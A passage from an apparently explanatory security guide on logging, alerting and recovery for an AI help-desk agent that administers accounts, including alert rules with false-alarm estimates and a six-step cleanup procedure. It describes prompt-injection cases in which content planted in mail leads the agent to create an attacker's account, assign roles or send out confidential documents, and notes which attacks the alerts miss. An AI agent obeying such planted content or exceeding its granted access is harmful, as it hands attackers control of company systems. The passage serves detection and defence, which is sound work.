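| Decision | The rule that allowed or refused the call, its version and any approver | The gateway |
| Account change | The account and its roles before and after | The directory |

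The credential for each task should carry the session number, so that the directory can store the number with the change. Otherwise investigators would have to match calls to accounts by name and time, which gets difficult when several technicians are working at once.

The directory should write the last part because a tool's reply may leave out some effects. At the help desk, for example, a directory rule might add every new account to a staff group without the reply from `create_user` showing it. *World of Workflows* (2026), a test environment for business software, can show an agent both the tool's reply and the changes each call caused.

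The origin part should show both what influenced an account and what justified it, a distinction Wang and colleagues draw in their survey of agent records. The honest contractor's email influenced the account, and her personnel entry justified it. For the false contractor, the log would contain an email but no personnel entry.

Nobody, especially the agent, should be able to rewrite the log. PACE, the system from Li and colleagues, only adds to its record, which includes calls that were refused, cancelled or had an uncertain outcome. A `create_user` call that timed out would therefore stay visible even if a retry succeeded. The log should leave out passwords and sign-in links. It will still contain text written by strangers, so an agent that helps investigators read it should have no administrative tools.

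### Two alert rules

The log makes two useful alerts possible:

```
ALERT 1: unexplained account change
  the directory shows a new account or role, and
    no approved personnel entry matches it, or
    no logged call or employee's sign-in accounts for it

ALERT 2: tool that doesn't fit the request
  the agent calls a tool that tasks of this kind
    do not normally use
```

The first alert would catch the false contractor's account if the controls had let it through, and also an account that someone created with a stolen credential. False alerts should be rare. If the company makes 500 account and role changes a month and the paperwork is late for 2% of them, there would be ten false alerts a month.

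The second follows AppOmni's advice to compare the original task with the tools the agent used. It would catch an agent that assigns a role while summarising a ticket, but would miss the false contractor because the technician asked the agent to create accounts.

The second alert also takes much more work. With 20,000 sessions a month and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it produces about 200 false alerts, or ten every working day. At 15 minutes each, they take 50 hours a month. If there are two real attacks and the rule catches both, about one alert in a hundred is real, and the people checking them may stop looking closely. Limiting the rule to sessions that call `create_user` or `assign_role` would reduce the work. If there are 1,000 of those a month and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, there would be only ten false alerts. However, the rule would no longer detect an agent that sends out a confidential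 document.

Neither alert catches an attacker who uses an employee's stolen account to request a role the employee is due, because the personnel entry matches and the call fits the request. The company can test both alerts in the copy by switching off the controls, letting an attack succeed and timing how long someone takes to respond.

### Recovering from an unauthorised account

When an alert turns out to be real, the order of the response matters because the attacker may still be signed in. The company should immediately suspend the agent's administrative credentials, since the planted content could lead the agent to create the attacker's account again.

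1. Disable the account. Deleting it could destroy the roles and history that investigators need.
2. Revoke its sessions and tokens. In many systems, someone who has already signed in can keep working after an administrator disables the account, and a program with a token may not need to sign in at all.
3. Undo role changes. These include roles the account gave to other people, and group memberships the directory added automatically.
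4. Find what else the account created. The search should cover other accounts, login keys, mail-forwarding rules, scheduled tasks and new agents, like the one in the ChatGPT builder attack. Each new account goes back to the first step.
5. Remove the planted content from mail, files and memory. The origin records identify the first message, and stored labels help find saved attachments, replies that quote it and anything the agent wrote from it. Investigators should keep a copy where no agent can read it.
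6. Add the chain to the tests, along with a matched honest task. The new test should succeed as an attack with the old controls and fail with the repaired ones. The agent gets its administrative credentials back only after the honest task works too.
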